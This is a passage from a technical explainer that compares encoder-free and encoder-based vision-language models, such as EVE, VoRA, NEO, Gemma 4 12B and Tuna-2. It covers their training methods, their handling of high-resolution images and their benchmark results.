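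EVE, which researchers in Dalian and Beijing released in June 2024, starts from Vicuna-7B. Its input module is more elaborate than Fuyu's single matrix. The module cuts the image into 14-pixel patches and averages each two-by-two block, so each visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels. A small attention step then lets each averaged vector draw on its own four patches. Another attention step builds a start token from all the patches, which gives the causal decoder some information about the whole image before the first patch. Removing either attention step changed the scores on four benchmarks by less than a point.

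EVE's second training signal matters more. A short caption gives the model little information about any particular patch, so the developers also passed each training image through CLIP. An extra module combined the decoder's vectors from every fourth layer, and a loss pulled the result toward CLIP's vector for the same part of the picture. In simplified form, the whole loss is

$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\frac{f_i}{\|f_i\|}-\frac{c_i}{\|c_i\|}\right\|^2$$

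where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $f_i$ is the combined decoder vector for region $i$, $c_i$ is CLIP's vector for that region, and $N$ is the number of regions. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs in this way is called distillation. The finished EVE needs neither CLIP nor the extra module.

EVE's developers also used encoders to prepare their training data. They selected 15 million of their 33 million images by sorting web pictures into 50,000 clusters with EVA-CLIP and keeping the 300 nearest the centre of each. Two encoder-based models, LLaVA-1.5 and Emu2, then wrote captions for all 33 million.

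The developers first froze Vicuna and trained only the new modules, on 16 million of these images. They then trained the whole model on all 33 million and tuned it on LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction samples. Training took about nine days on 16 A100 GPUs, or about 3,500 GPU-hours, roughly 17 times as many as LLaVA-1.5 took. A high-resolution version used another 1.2 million instruction samples.

*Unveiling Encoder-Free Vision-Language Models* tests both the frozen stage and distillation. The scores below are on VQAv2, after training on 4 or 8 million captioned images and the same instruction data.

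| Training method | 4 million images | 8 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Without distillation from CLIP | 66.4 | 69.4 |
| Without the frozen stage | 64.6 | 50.2 |

Without the frozen stage, doubling the data made the model much worse. The developers suspect that the input module, which starts with random weights, feeds the language model so much noise that training collapses. Distillation from CLIP helps but is less critical. On this test, the version without it needed 8 million images to match the full method trained on 4 million.

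The high-resolution EVE scored 78.6 on VQAv2, about the same as the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 (78.5) and higher than Fuyu (74.2). But it used larger images than LLaVA-1.5 and nearly three times as much instruction data, and the standard version of EVE scored only 75.4. On MMBench, even the high-resolution version trailed LLaVA-1.5, 52.3 to 64.3. EVE often failed to follow instructions such as answering with an option letter, which probably explains part of that gap.

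### Separate weights for images

EVE, like Fuyu and the similar early model SOLO, uses the same weights for images and text. As EVE trained on more image data, its ScienceQA score fell from 65.3 to 63.0, a sign of the forgetting that CogVLM was designed to prevent. EVE's developers suggested either mixing in text-only data or giving each kind of input its own weights.

Mono-InternVL and EVEv2 use the second approach. Mono-InternVL has separate expert modules for visual and text tokens. EVEv2 goes further and gives each token type its own copy of every linear and normalization layer. *EVEv2* reports that this separation reduces interference between the two. But Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Vision as LoRA*, object that these copies double the language model's parameters, the same drawback as in CogVLM.

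Their own model, VoRA, adds weights for vision during pretraining and later merges them into the language model. It uses LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thinner matrices:

$$W'=W+BA,\qquad W\in\mathbb{R}^{m\times n},\quad B\in\mathbb{R}^{m\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times n}$$

Pretraining changes only the added matrices, $A$ and $B$, and an input module of 6 million parameters. With the rank $r$ set to 1,024, $A$ and $B$ have about 2 billion parameters in total, compared with 7 billion in the language model. After pretraining, the developers compute $W'$ once and store it in place of $W$, so the input module is the only addition to the finished model's size.

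The merged matrices also process text, so VoRA, unlike CogVLM, does not guarantee that text-only answers stay the same. Wang, Ye and colleagues found that long training on captions alone slightly weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, so they mixed 6.4 million text samples with their 30.4 million captioned images.

VoRA also learns from an encoder, AIMv2, but it copies the encoder layer by layer. If the encoder has $M$ layers and produces $S$ vectors per layer, the distillation loss is

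$$L_{\text{distill}}=\frac{1}{MS}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big(1-\cos\big(g_i(h_{i,s}),\,v_{i,s}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_{i,s}$ is the language model's vector for part $s$ of the image at layer $i$, $v_{i,s}$ is the encoder's vector at the same layer, and $g_i$ is a small projection that the developers discard after pretraining. For vectors of length one, the squared distance in EVE's loss equals $2(1-\cos)$, so both losses measure the same kind of match. The main difference is that VoRA has to match every layer of the encoder.

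The developers compared different versions of VoRA by their average score on eight benchmarks.

| Attention among visual tokens | Distillation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | None | 50.6 |
| Bidirectional | None | 50.7 |
| Causal | Every encoder layer | 53.2 |
| Bidirectional | Last encoder layer only | 52.9 |
| Bidirectional | Every encoder layer | 55.6 |

The bidirectional mask added only 0.1 points without distillation but 2.4 points with distillation at every layer. This is probably because the encoder's vector for a patch reflects the whole image, and under a causal mask the early patches lack the information needed to reproduce it. A bidirectional mask slightly lowered CogVLM's scores, but its encoder had already related the patches to one another.

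When Wang, Ye and colleagues trained all of the language model's weights instead of using LoRA, as VoRA does, the loss tended to jump suddenly and never recover. Only one of several attempts succeeded. It used a lower learning rate and learned more slowly than VoRA. Halving the LoRA rank gave the same average of 55.6, so the exact number of extra weights seems less important. The developers report that VoRA can match conventional encoder-based models when it has enough data. They expect it to be weaker on subjects such as celebrities and artworks, which they did not add to the training images.

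### New layers in front of the language model

In *From Pixels to Words*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) protected the language model without copying its weights or imitating an encoder. Their model, NEO, puts new layers in front of a pretrained Qwen3, with 12 in the 2.2-billion-parameter version and 6 in the 9-billion version. During pretraining, they froze Qwen3's original weights, so the new layers had to learn to produce vectors that Qwen3 could use. They later trained all the layers together.

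The new layers sit where an image encoder would, and they let all the patches of an image attend to one another. But they start from random weights, and text passes through them too, so image and text can interact from the first layer.

Where Fuyu numbers all patches in a single line, NEO gives each token a sequence number, a row and a column, and lengthens the queries and keys to match. Apart from scaling, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is then a sum of three parts:

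$$s_{ij}=q_i^{\text{seq}}\cdot k_j^{\text{seq}}+q_i^{\text{row}}\cdot k_j^{\text{row}}+q_i^{\text{col}}\cdot k_j^{\text{col}}$$

All patches of an image share one sequence number, and text tokens have zero for both row and column. The key weights for rows and columns start at zero, so at first they add nothing to the attention score and Qwen3's attention works as it did before. These additions make each layer about 10% larger.

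NEO was trained on 345 million captioned images, then on 40 million samples that included conversations, object detection and text reading, and finally on about 4 million instruction samples. In the first two stages, the developers mixed text-only and image data in a 3:7 ratio. NEO learned only by predicting text, which may be one reason it used about ten times as much image data as EVE or VoRA. The encoder-based InternVL2-8B wrote some of the captions, so NEO still benefited indirectly from an encoder. Diao and colleagues say that NEO approaches the performance of the leading encoder-based models of similar size.

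### Chameleon's discrete codes

The image tokenizer in Meta's Chameleon represents a 512 by 512 image as 1,024 discrete codes, each chosen from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Each code takes 13 bits, so the image takes up about 1.7 kilobytes, compared with 786 kilobytes of raw pixel values. Because the codes work like words, Chameleon can also generate an image by predicting them one at a time.

Meta found that the tokenizer was poor at reconstructing images that contain a lot of text, which limits how well Chameleon can read documents.

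Chameleon was also difficult to train. It uses the same weights for text and image tokens, and Meta found that competition between the two kinds of token gradually increased the size of their vectors. Training could seem stable for a long time before it failed. Meta's remedies included normalizing the queries and keys, which limits the size of the attention scores. Diao and colleagues also cite Chameleon as an example of unstable training.

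### Gemma 4 12B and its 35 million parameters

Google DeepMind trained Gemma 4 12B from scratch, so there was no pretrained language model whose abilities had to be preserved. According to Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, the encoders were removed to reduce latency and memory use.

The other Gemma 4 models have image encoders of 150 or 550 million parameters, which Google DeepMind kept frozen during pretraining. These encoders process 16-pixel patches and then pool each three-by-three block, so each visual token covers 48 by 48 pixels. Gemma 4 12B takes 48-pixel patches directly. According to Grootendorst's *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B*, pooling smaller patches would make little difference without an encoder to enrich them first.

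The code in vLLM shows how the model turns a patch into a vector. A patch has 48 × 48 pixels with three colour values each, which gives a list $p$ of 6,912 numbers. If the patch is in column $x$ and row $y$, the module computes

$$h=\text{LN}\big(\text{LN}(W\,\text{LN}(p)+b)+C_x+R_y\big),\qquad W\in\mathbb{R}^{3840\times 6912}$$

LN is layer normalization, which subtracts the average from each number in a list, divides by the standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. $C_x$ and $R_y$ are learned vectors for the column and the row. Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* gives the sizes of the position tables, which are enough to account for the 35 million parameters that Google DeepMind reports.

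| Part | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Patch projection | 6,912 × 3,840 | 26.5 million |
| Column table | 1,120 × 3,840 | 4.3 million |
| Row table | 1,120 × 3,840 | 4.3 million |
| Total | | 35.1 million |

Offsets and normalization weights add less than 0.1 million. The matrix accounts for only about three quarters of the 35 million parameters, although Google DeepMind describes them as one large matrix multiplication. The 35 million excludes a final linear layer, from 3,840 numbers to 3,840, which would add 14.7 million. The Gemma 4 models with encoders have a similar layer after the encoder, so leaving it out is reasonable when comparing the 35 million with their 550 million.

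Each position table has 1,120 entries because an image can have up to 1,120 visual tokens, which could in principle form a single row or column. Using separate tables for rows and columns saves space, since a single table with one vector for every combination of row and column would take 4.8 billion parameters.

Unlike Fuyu's projection, this one can't preserve every possible patch, because it has 6,912 inputs and only 3,840 outputs. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so the loss there may be slight, but it could matter more for small print. The first normalization also removes information about brightness. An all-white patch and an all-black one become the same vector, so the model has to distinguish them by their surroundings.

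On MMMU Pro, a harder version of MMMU, Gemma 4 12B scored 69.1. The next smaller and next larger Gemma 4 models, which both have image encoders, scored 52.6 and 73.8. The 12B model's score is roughly what one would expect for its size, so dropping the encoder evidently did no great harm. Google DeepMind reports no version of the 12B model with an encoder, which would be needed to detect a smaller effect.

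### Is Inkling encoder-free?

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a much larger open-weight model, on 15 July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of which are active for each token. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) reports that it was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) calls Inkling's image module a "hierarchical patch encoder", while akhaliq calls the architecture encoder-free on a demo page. According to Raschka, the module is a four-layer hMLP (hierarchical multilayer perceptron). Each layer merges neighbouring groups of pixels into larger ones, until a single vector represents the whole patch.

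The model card recommends images of at least 40 pixels on each side, which would be consistent with a patch size of 40 pixels. If the patches are that size, each has 4,800 colour values, fewer than the 6,144 numbers in each of Inkling's internal vectors, so the module has enough room to keep all the pixel information.

Inkling can fairly be called "encoder-free" if an encoder is a network that relates patches to one another. Its module processes each patch separately and leaves the decoder to relate them, as Gemma 4 12B does. But the module's four layers can do more than a single projection could, such as detecting an edge or part of a letter before the decoder starts. Inkling is therefore less purely encoder-free than Fuyu, though it is much closer to Fuyu than to LLaVA.

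Inkling scored 73.5% on MMMU Pro, compared with 79.0% for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model of similar size with an image encoder. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gap is weak evidence about their image modules.

### How small can the decoder be?

Hugging Face tried to train an encoder-free model on a single H100 GPU for about $100. The model's input module is a smaller version of Gemma 4 12B's and splits a 512 by 512 image into 256 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The training data came from FineVision, a public collection of 24 million samples.

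The first attempt used SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters. The model wrote fluent sentences that had nothing to do with the pictures, and described a photo of a monkey as a "2D image with black background". After eight hours of training, a 360-million-parameter version also described things that weren't there.

For the third attempt, Hugging Face switched the language model to Qwen3-1.7B and looked for simpler samples, because FineVision includes difficult material such as chemical diagrams and images of mathematical notation. When trained on small subsets, the model memorized the samples and got worse on new ones. Only a combination of two sets of detailed image descriptions, about 1.15 million samples in all, gave good results. After 43 hours of training, most of the model's answers matched the picture, although it could still mistake a cat for a dog.

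LLaVA's instruction data was one of the subsets that proved too small, though it had been enough for LLaVA because CLIP could already process images.

The experiment doesn't show how large the decoder has to be, because Hugging Face never tried the two smaller models on the simpler data. Hugging Face also judged the results by reading sample answers and gave no benchmark scores. But SmolVLM-256M combines the same 135-million-parameter language model with a 93-million-parameter SigLIP encoder, so a language model of that size can evidently be useful when an encoder does much of the visual processing.

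### Models that also generate images

Models that both understand and generate images have often used an encoder such as CLIP for understanding and a separate variational autoencoder (VAE) for generation. The VAE compresses images into a small grid of vectors, and the model generates new images in that compressed form. Some developers have now removed both the encoder and the VAE.

SenseTime's *NEO-unify* presents an early version of such a model, built on NEO. To find out how much detail the model retains, SenseTime froze the part that understands images and trained another part to reconstruct the original picture from the frozen part's output. The 2-billion-parameter model's reconstructions reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.56 decibels, compared with 32.65 for the VAE of Flux, an image generator. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 6.7 and 5.9 on a scale from 0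 to 255, so the frozen part had kept most of the pixel information.

*Tuna-2* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what an encoder adds. It compares two models trained at Meta, both starting from Qwen2.5-7B. The Tuna-2 model uses a simple projection of 16-pixel patches, while Tuna-R passes images through a SigLIP 2 encoder. The main pretraining used 550 million image-text pairs, 30% for learning to write captions and 70% for learning to generate images.

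For generation, the models learn to remove noise. They receive a mixture $x_t=t\,x_1+(1-t)\,x_0$ of a real image $x_1$ and random noise $x_0$, and predict the clean image $\hat{x}$. The loss compares the direction of change that this prediction implies with the true direction from noise to image:

$$L=\left\|\frac{\hat{x}-x_t}{1-t}-(x_1-x_0)\right\|^2=\frac{\|\hat{x}-x_1\|^2}{(1-t)^2}$$

The second form follows because $x_1-x_t=(1-t)(x_1-x_0)$. In that form, an error of a given size adds more to the loss when the image is nearly clean. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and moves toward its own prediction in small steps.

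Late in pretraining, the developers also hid up to half of the patches in some of the images. In a smaller experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, this raised Tuna-2's score on CountBench, a counting test, from 53.4 to 57.6, and Tuna-R's from 57.2 to 58.2. Tuna-R may have gained less because SigLIP 2 had already been trained on a similar task.

The full-sized Tuna-2 beat Tuna-R on nine of twelve tests of image understanding, tied on one and lost on two. The average difference was 1.7 points. The table shows six of these tests and two of image generation.

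| Test | Tuna-R (with encoder) | Tuna-2 (encoder-free) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions (MM-Vet) | 46.7 | 51.7 |
| Counting (CountBench) | 77.8 | 81.7 |
| Small details in large images (V*) | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Text recognition (OCRBench) | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| University-level questions (MMMU) | 51.1 | 50.7 |
| Generating an image from a description (GenEval) | 0.88 | 0.87 |
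| Editing an image (ImgEdit) | 4.18 | 4.09 |

The encoder gave Tuna-R an early advantage. On the three understanding benchmarks that Liu, Ren and colleagues tracked during training, Tuna-R led at first, but Tuna-2 later overtook it. In the smaller experiment, which stopped after 100,000 steps, Tuna-R was still ahead on all four benchmarks.

Tuna-2 and the encoder-based Tuna-R could also reconstruct an input image accurately after a little extra training, with peak signal-to-noise ratios of 32.80 decibels for Tuna-2 and 32.22 for Tuna-R. This suggests that a model with an encoder can keep most pixel detail, at least when it is also trained to generate images.

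This comparison is better controlled than most because the two models share a language model and training data. But the paper gives only one result per model, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. Most of the training pairs also trained the models to produce pixels, which may have helped Tuna-2 make up for its missing encoder. A model trained only on text answers might not catch up as easily. Tuna-2 also doesn't beat encoder-based models in general. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has an encoder and doesn't generate images, scored 71.2 on V* and 58.6 on MMMU, well above both Tuna models.

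## How does each design handle large and detailed images?

Recognising a dog takes far fewer pixels than reading a menu on a computer screen. To read 20-pixel-high letters in a 1,920 × 1,080 screenshot, a model needs enough pixels per letter to tell an "e" from a "c", but every additional visual token requires more computation.

### Why resolution matters and what it costs

LLaVA's developers (2024) compared CLIP encoders that take 224-pixel and 336-pixel images. The larger input, which also more than doubles the number of visual tokens, raised the score from 62.2 to 74.5 on DocVQA and from 60.3 to 65.2 on ChartQA, which has questions about charts. The ScienceQA score fell slightly, from 71.9 to 71.0. Encoder size mattered less. An encoder with 8 billion parameters scored 69.8 on DocVQA even with 448-pixel images, lower than the 336-pixel CLIP, which has only 0.3 billion parameters.

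In another test, the developers kept a small model's weights the same and changed only the images it received. The model had been trained on pictures cut into as many as four 384-pixel tiles, plus a shrunken copy of the whole picture. With only the shrunken copy, its DocVQA score fell from 58.8 to 37.3 and its ChartQA score from 49.2 to 29.0, while its ScienceQA score hardly changed. Adding a single tile, which was a second copy of the whole picture at the same size, raised the DocVQA score to 44.9. This tile can have added little detail, so part of the original drop probably came from giving the model an input format it had not been trained on.

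Attention becomes expensive quickly as images get larger. Hong and colleagues give the example of a 1,120-pixel square, which has 6,400 patches of 14 pixels. That is 25 times as many patches as in a 224-pixel square, and 625 times as many pairs for attention to compare. The rest of a transformer layer grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. For $n$ tokens with vectors of length $d$, one layer takes roughly

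$$C(n)\approx 24\,nd^2+4\,n^2d$$

operations, where the first term is for the weight matrices and the second for bidirectional attention. The two are equal when $n=6d$. This happens at about 6,100 tokens in ViT-Large, where $d$ is 1,024, and at about 24,600 in Vicuna-7B, where $d$ is 4,096. The quadratic cost therefore becomes a problem in the image encoder first. In the language model, a few thousand visual tokens are expensive mainly because each one has to pass through billions of weights.

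### A fixed square

LLaVA-1.5's encoder has one learned position vector for each place in a 24 by 24 grid, so it accepts only 336-pixel squares. The original code pads an image to a square before resizing it, as the user enhaoz points out in the Hugging Face discussion *image processing is different from the github version*. The screenshot therefore becomes a 1,920-pixel square with blank bands above and below. Shrinking this to 336 pixels multiplies every length by 0.175, which leaves the letters 3.5 pixels high, too small to tell many of them apart. Of the 576 visual tokens, 240 cover only padding.

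The Hugging Face version of the model seemed to crop images instead. Cropping to the central square would leave the letters 6.2 pixels high but cut off 44% of the screen.

### Tiles and an overview

Interpolating CLIP's position vectors onto a finer grid lets it accept a larger image. Liu and colleagues objected that this usually requires more training on a large set of image-text pairs, and that the model still accepts only one image size. For an experimental model, LLaVA-1.5-HD, they cut the image into tiles of the size that CLIP already accepts, encoded each tile separately and joined the results into one grid. They dropped the tokens that covered only padding and added a special token at the end of each row, much like Fuyu's newline token.

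They also added an overview, a shrunken copy of the whole image, because no single tile shows how the parts fit together. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the overview raised the MM-Vet score from 31.9 to 35.1 and the MME score from 1,425.8 to 1,497.5.

Liu and colleagues noticed that the model hallucinated less with larger images. They suggest that when training answers mention details too small for the model to make out, it learns to invent such details. Their POPE scores rose by half a point at most, which is weak evidence of less hallucination, but POPE would miss most invented details.

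*LLaVA-NeXT* (2024) brought tiling into the main LLaVA family. This model can arrange its 336-pixel tiles in a two-by-two square or in a strip of up to four. (The released version's strips seem to stop at three, according to the list of sizes in *Batch processing expects images of same size*, another Hugging Face discussion.) With $a$ by $b$ tiles, an overview and $T$ tokens for each, the number of visual tokens is

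$$L=(ab+1)\,T$$

or 2,880 for a two-by-two square. This arrangement preserves the most detail in the screenshot, because a horizontal strip is only 336 pixels high. The screenshot shrinks to 672 by 378 pixels and the letters to 7. Without the padding, about 1,300 tokens remain for the tiles, plus 576 for the overview.

When an image is split into tiles, patches on opposite sides of a border can't attend to each other inside the encoder, so if a border runs through a word, the language model has to put the halves together. Even so, *LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that tiling worked better than encoding the whole image at once. It compared four pairs of models built with SigLIP 2 and Qwen3, trained on the same data and given the same budget of visual tokens for the language model. One model in each pair encoded the whole image at once, and the other encoded tiles plus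 an overview. The tiled model had the higher average over eight benchmarks in every pair, by 0.5 to 1.7 points, and led by 3.6 to 5.5 points on OCRBench, which tests text recognition.

The whole-image models did better, however, on the Chinese version of MMBench in all four pairs. SigLIP 2 might have been a poor choice for encoding large images whole, so Fang and colleagues repeated the test with MoonViT, an encoder pretrained on images at their original resolution, and slicing still led by about 1.3 points. They think slicing helps because the encoder can focus on local patterns in each slice.

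### CogAgent's side branch

Hong and colleagues wanted CogAgent to read whole screens without passing thousands of visual tokens through CogVLM's decoder. They had noticed that a 224-pixel image shows most objects and the general layout but not small text, and that models built for reading documents can work with shorter vectors, of 1,536 numbers compared with CogVLM's 4,096.

CogAgent encodes each image twice. CogVLM's large encoder processes a 224-pixel version, and the resulting 256 visual tokens enter the decoder's input sequence. A smaller encoder with 0.3 billion parameters processes a 1,120-pixel version and produces 6,400 vectors that stay outside the sequence. In every decoder layer, an added cross-attention step gives the visual and text tokens access to those vectors. Flamingo also uses cross-attention, but it first condenses the image to 64 vectors.

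The saving comes from the shape of the attention computation. With $L_T$ text tokens, attention in CogAgent's decoder takes work proportional to

$$(256+L_T)\cdot 6400\cdot 1024+(256+L_T)^2\cdot 4096$$

where 1,024 is the combined length of the queries in the new cross-attention step and 4,096 is that of the decoder's own. Putting all 6,400 vectors into the sequence would take $(6400+L_T)^2\cdot 4096$. For 100 text tokens, CogAgent's design needs about a sixtieth as much. Hong and colleagues report that the whole model, with its 1,120-pixel input, uses less than half the FLOPs of CogVLM at 490 pixels.

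Resizing the screenshot to a 1,120-pixel square leaves the letters about 21 pixels high but squeezes them to 58% of their width. CogAgent read text well by 2023 standards, beating earlier general-purpose models on DocVQA by 16.2 points. Its training also included 107 million images for text recognition, so the improvement can't all be credited to the side branch.

### Encoders that accept the original size and shape

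Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL has an encoder trained from scratch on images of varying size, so it needs neither tiles nor a fixed square. Such an encoder can't rely on a table with one vector for each place in a fixed grid. Many encoders of this kind instead use a two-dimensional form of rotary position encoding, which treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the patch's position. Some pairs rotate according to the column $x$ and others according to the row $y$. Apart from scaling, the attention score between two patches is then

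$$s=\sum_{m\in A} q_m^{\top}R\big(\theta_m(x'-x)\big)k_m+\sum_{m\in B} q_m^{\top}R\big(\theta_m(y'-y)\big)k_m$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two groups of pairs, $q_m$ is a pair from the query of the patch at $(x,y)$, $k_m$ is the matching pair from the key of the patch at $(x',y')$, $\theta_m$ is a fixed rotation speed, and $R$ rotates a pair by the given angle. The formula depends only on the column and row distances between patches, so "three patches to the left" has the same effect anywhere in an image of any size. Google DeepMind uses this method in Gemma 4's encoders, along with learned position vectors.

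Qwen2.5-VL rounds the screenshot's sides to multiples of 28 pixels, which makes it 1,932 by 1,092 and keeps the letters 20 pixels high. The encoder processes the image as 10,764 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. In most layers, each patch attends only to others in a small window, which avoids most of the quadratic growth in computation. The model then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, so the language model receives 2,691 visual tokens.

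### Pooling and compression

Merging or averaging patches after the encoder shortens the sequence for the language model, but too much of it makes fine text harder for the model to read. Averaging LLaVA's visual tokens down to a quarter of their original number cut training time from 6.5 hours to 4.2, but it also lowered the DocVQA score from 58.8 to 46.9 and the ChartQA score from 49.2 to 38.0. The POPE score fell by only 0.4 points.

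They recommend increasing resolution before increasing the number of tokens, because it adds less to training time. Their results for documents don't clearly support this. With the limit fixed at 3,645 visual tokens, allowing 36 tiles instead of four lowered the DocVQA score from 58.8 to 56.7, although the InfographicVQA score rose from 25.7 to 27.1. Doubling the token limit then raised the DocVQA score to 62.7, and raising the limit to 12,393 brought no further improvement. Reading dense text evidently requires enough tokens as well as high resolution.

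The method of compression matters too. Fang and colleagues compared merging neighbouring patches with using learned queries like those in BLIP-2. Merging scored 3.6 and 6.9 points higher in two tests with the tokens cut to a quarter, and 0.4 to 1.2 points higher in three with the tokens cut to a sixteenth. Merging keeps the layout of the image, whereas with learned queries the model has to infer where things are.

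Both methods come after the encoder, so they do nothing to reduce its own cost. Fang and colleagues therefore put a merging step inside SigLIP 2, after the sixth layer. Patches first attend to one another within two-by-two blocks, and a small network then combines each block into one vector. To avoid disrupting the pretrained encoder, this network starts with weights copied from the sixth layer. Apart from a difference in normalization, its initial output is

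$$\tilde{x}=\frac14\sum_{j=1}^{4}\big(y_j+F(y_j)\big)$$

where $y_1$ to $y_4$ are the four vectors after attention and $F$ is the sixth layer's feed-forward network. The block's new vector thus starts out as the average of what that network would have produced for each patch separately.

The later layers process a quarter as many vectors, which cuts the encoder's computation per slice by 56%, from 3,555 to 1,573 billion FLOPs. Another merging step after the encoder reduces the number of vectors to a sixteenth of the original. In five training runs with up to 64 million samples, the average score stayed within 0.8 points of that of a model that did all its merging after the encoder. But placing the merging step inside the encoder after the third layer cut the average score from 70.7 to about 39, presumably because the vectors were not yet ready to be merged.

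*CoVisco* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder, designed mainly for video, that learns to summarise its input. It adds 100 summary tokens to each segment of a video, so a 64-frame clip in four segments can reach the language model as 400 tokens. The encoder also keeps the individual patch vectors, and a small selector can pass the most useful ones to the language model. The model remains weaker on images with a lot of text.

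### Fuyu's rows of patches

The screenshot is exactly the largest size that Fuyu accepts without shrinking the image. Fuyu splits it into 2,304 patches in 36 rows, which take up 2,340 positions with one newline token per row. Hugging Face lists Fuyu's context length as 16,384 positions, so six such screenshots would fit with some room for conversation.

The letters stay 20 pixels high, so no detail is lost to resizing. But the decoder alone has to recognize them. The patch grid doesn't line up with the letters, so one "e" may sit in the middle of a patch while another straddles two. Each position gives different pixel values and therefore a different vector. An image encoder has the same problem, but it usually has smaller patches and many layers trained specifically to process them.

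### Gemma 4's token budgets

Gemma 4 lets the user choose a maximum of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 visual tokens per image. Google DeepMind's resizing algorithm then finds dimensions that nearly use up this budget while roughly preserving the image's shape. Each token covers a square of $m=48$ pixels in the resized image. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$ and a budget of $N_{\max}$, the algorithm computes a scale and rounds down to whole squares:

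$$f=\sqrt{\frac{N_{\max}\,m^2}{HW}},\qquad \text{columns}=\left\lfloor\frac{fW}{m}\right\rfloor,\qquad \text{rows}=\left\lfloor\frac{fH}{m}\right\rfloor$$

With a budget of 1,120 tokens, the scale for the screenshot is about 1.116, which gives 44 columns and 25 rows, or 1,100 tokens. The resized image is 2,112 by 1,200 pixels, and its letters are about 22 pixels high. Enlarging the screenshot adds no information, but it spreads the text over more tokens. With a budget of 280 tokens, the scale is about 0.558, which gives 22 columns and 12 rows, or 264 tokens, and the letters shrink to 10.7 pixels.

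| Model | Visual tokens | Height of a 20-pixel letter | Area of the screenshot per token, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | 3.5 | 80 × 80 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | About 1,900 | 7 | 40 × 40 in the tiles |
| CogAgent | 256, plus 6,400 vectors outside the sequence | 21, but narrower | 24 × 13.5 in the side branch |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2,691 | 20 | 28 × 28 |
| Fuyu | 2,304, plus 36 newline tokens | 20 | 30 × 30 |
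| Gemma 4, budget of 1,120 | 1,100 | 22 | 44 × 43 |
| Gemma 4, budget of 280 | 264 | 10.7 | 87 × 90 |

If the letters are 12 pixels wide and the lines 30 pixels apart, one Gemma 4 token covers about five letters at the larger budget and about 22 at the smaller one.

### When the budget shrinks

Google DeepMind tested all five Gemma 4 models at both budgets, which allows a rough comparison between the encoder-free 12B model and the encoder-based ones. The table shows scores on InfographicVQA and errors (lower is better) on OmniDocBench, which tests converting document pages into structured text.

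| Model | InfographicVQA, 1,120 tokens | InfographicVQA, 280 tokens | OmniDocBench error, 1,120 tokens | OmniDocBench error, 280 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 63.9 | 44.6 | 0.290 | 0.496 |
| E4B | 70.0 | 54.8 | 0.181 | 0.307 |
| 12B (encoder-free) | 88.4 | 58.7 | 0.164 | 0.408 |
| 26B-A4B | 89.3 | 77.8 | 0.149 | 0.269 |
| 31B | 92.0 | 82.8 | 0.131 | 0.201 |

On InfographicVQA, the 12B model is less than a point behind the 26B-A4B at the larger budget but 19 points behind at the smaller one. At the smaller budget, its OmniDocBench error is also higher than that of the much smaller E4B. Scores hardly changed on tasks that depend less on small print, such as MMMU Pro, where the 12B model lost 1.4 points and the others lost between 0.6 and 1.2.

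The missing encoder could explain the 12B model's steep decline. Every model receives the same resized screenshot, so they all lose the same pixels. At the smaller budget, an encoder-based Gemma 4 cuts the 1,056 by 576 image into 2,376 patches of 16 pixels. The encoder processes these patches and can recognise letters or parts of letters before the model pools each group of nine into a single visual token, so the token can carry that information.

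The 12B model has only 264 positions from the start. Its single linear projection can't recognise the same letter at different places in a patch, so it has to pass on enough of the pixel pattern for the decoder to do so. When a patch holds 22 small letters instead of five larger ones, neighbouring pixels differ more, and the projection, which has fewer outputs than inputs, is likely to lose more of the detail needed to read them. The decoder also has to identify all 22 letters from one vector.

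Model size alone is unlikely to explain the 12B's loss of 29.7 points on InfographicVQA. Among the encoder-based models, the loss shrinks steadily with size, from 19.3 points for the E2B to 15.2 for the E4B, 11.5 for the 26B-A4B and 9.2 for the 31B. A model between the E4B and the 26B-A4B in size might have been expected to lose about 13 points.

But these models also differ in ways other than size and the presence of an encoder. The 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3.8 billion of its parameters for each token, and the E4B has a smaller encoder than the two largest models. Training could matter even more. If the 12B model was trained on fewer images at small budgets, it might do badly at those budgets for that reason alone, and Google DeepMind doesn't report how often each model trained at each budget. Without an encoder-based 12B model trained at the same budgets, the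 cause remains uncertain. Still, anyone using Gemma 4 12B to read documents has good reason to choose the largest budget.

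## Does the image encoder still help when training is scaled up?

As with Gemma 4 12B, comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of the encoder, because the models also differ in data, size and compute. Comparisons of training compute also usually leave out the encoder's earlier training. Brown and colleagues point out that SigLIP 2 was trained on 40 billion image-text samples, or about 10 trillion image tokens, before anyone connected it to a language model.

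The alternative is to train both designs on the same data with the same compute, at several sizes, and measure how the difference changes with scale. Three research groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and their main results conflict.

### What a scaling law is

Researchers usually compare such models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, measured in nats. An average loss of 1 nat corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.5 nats to 61%.

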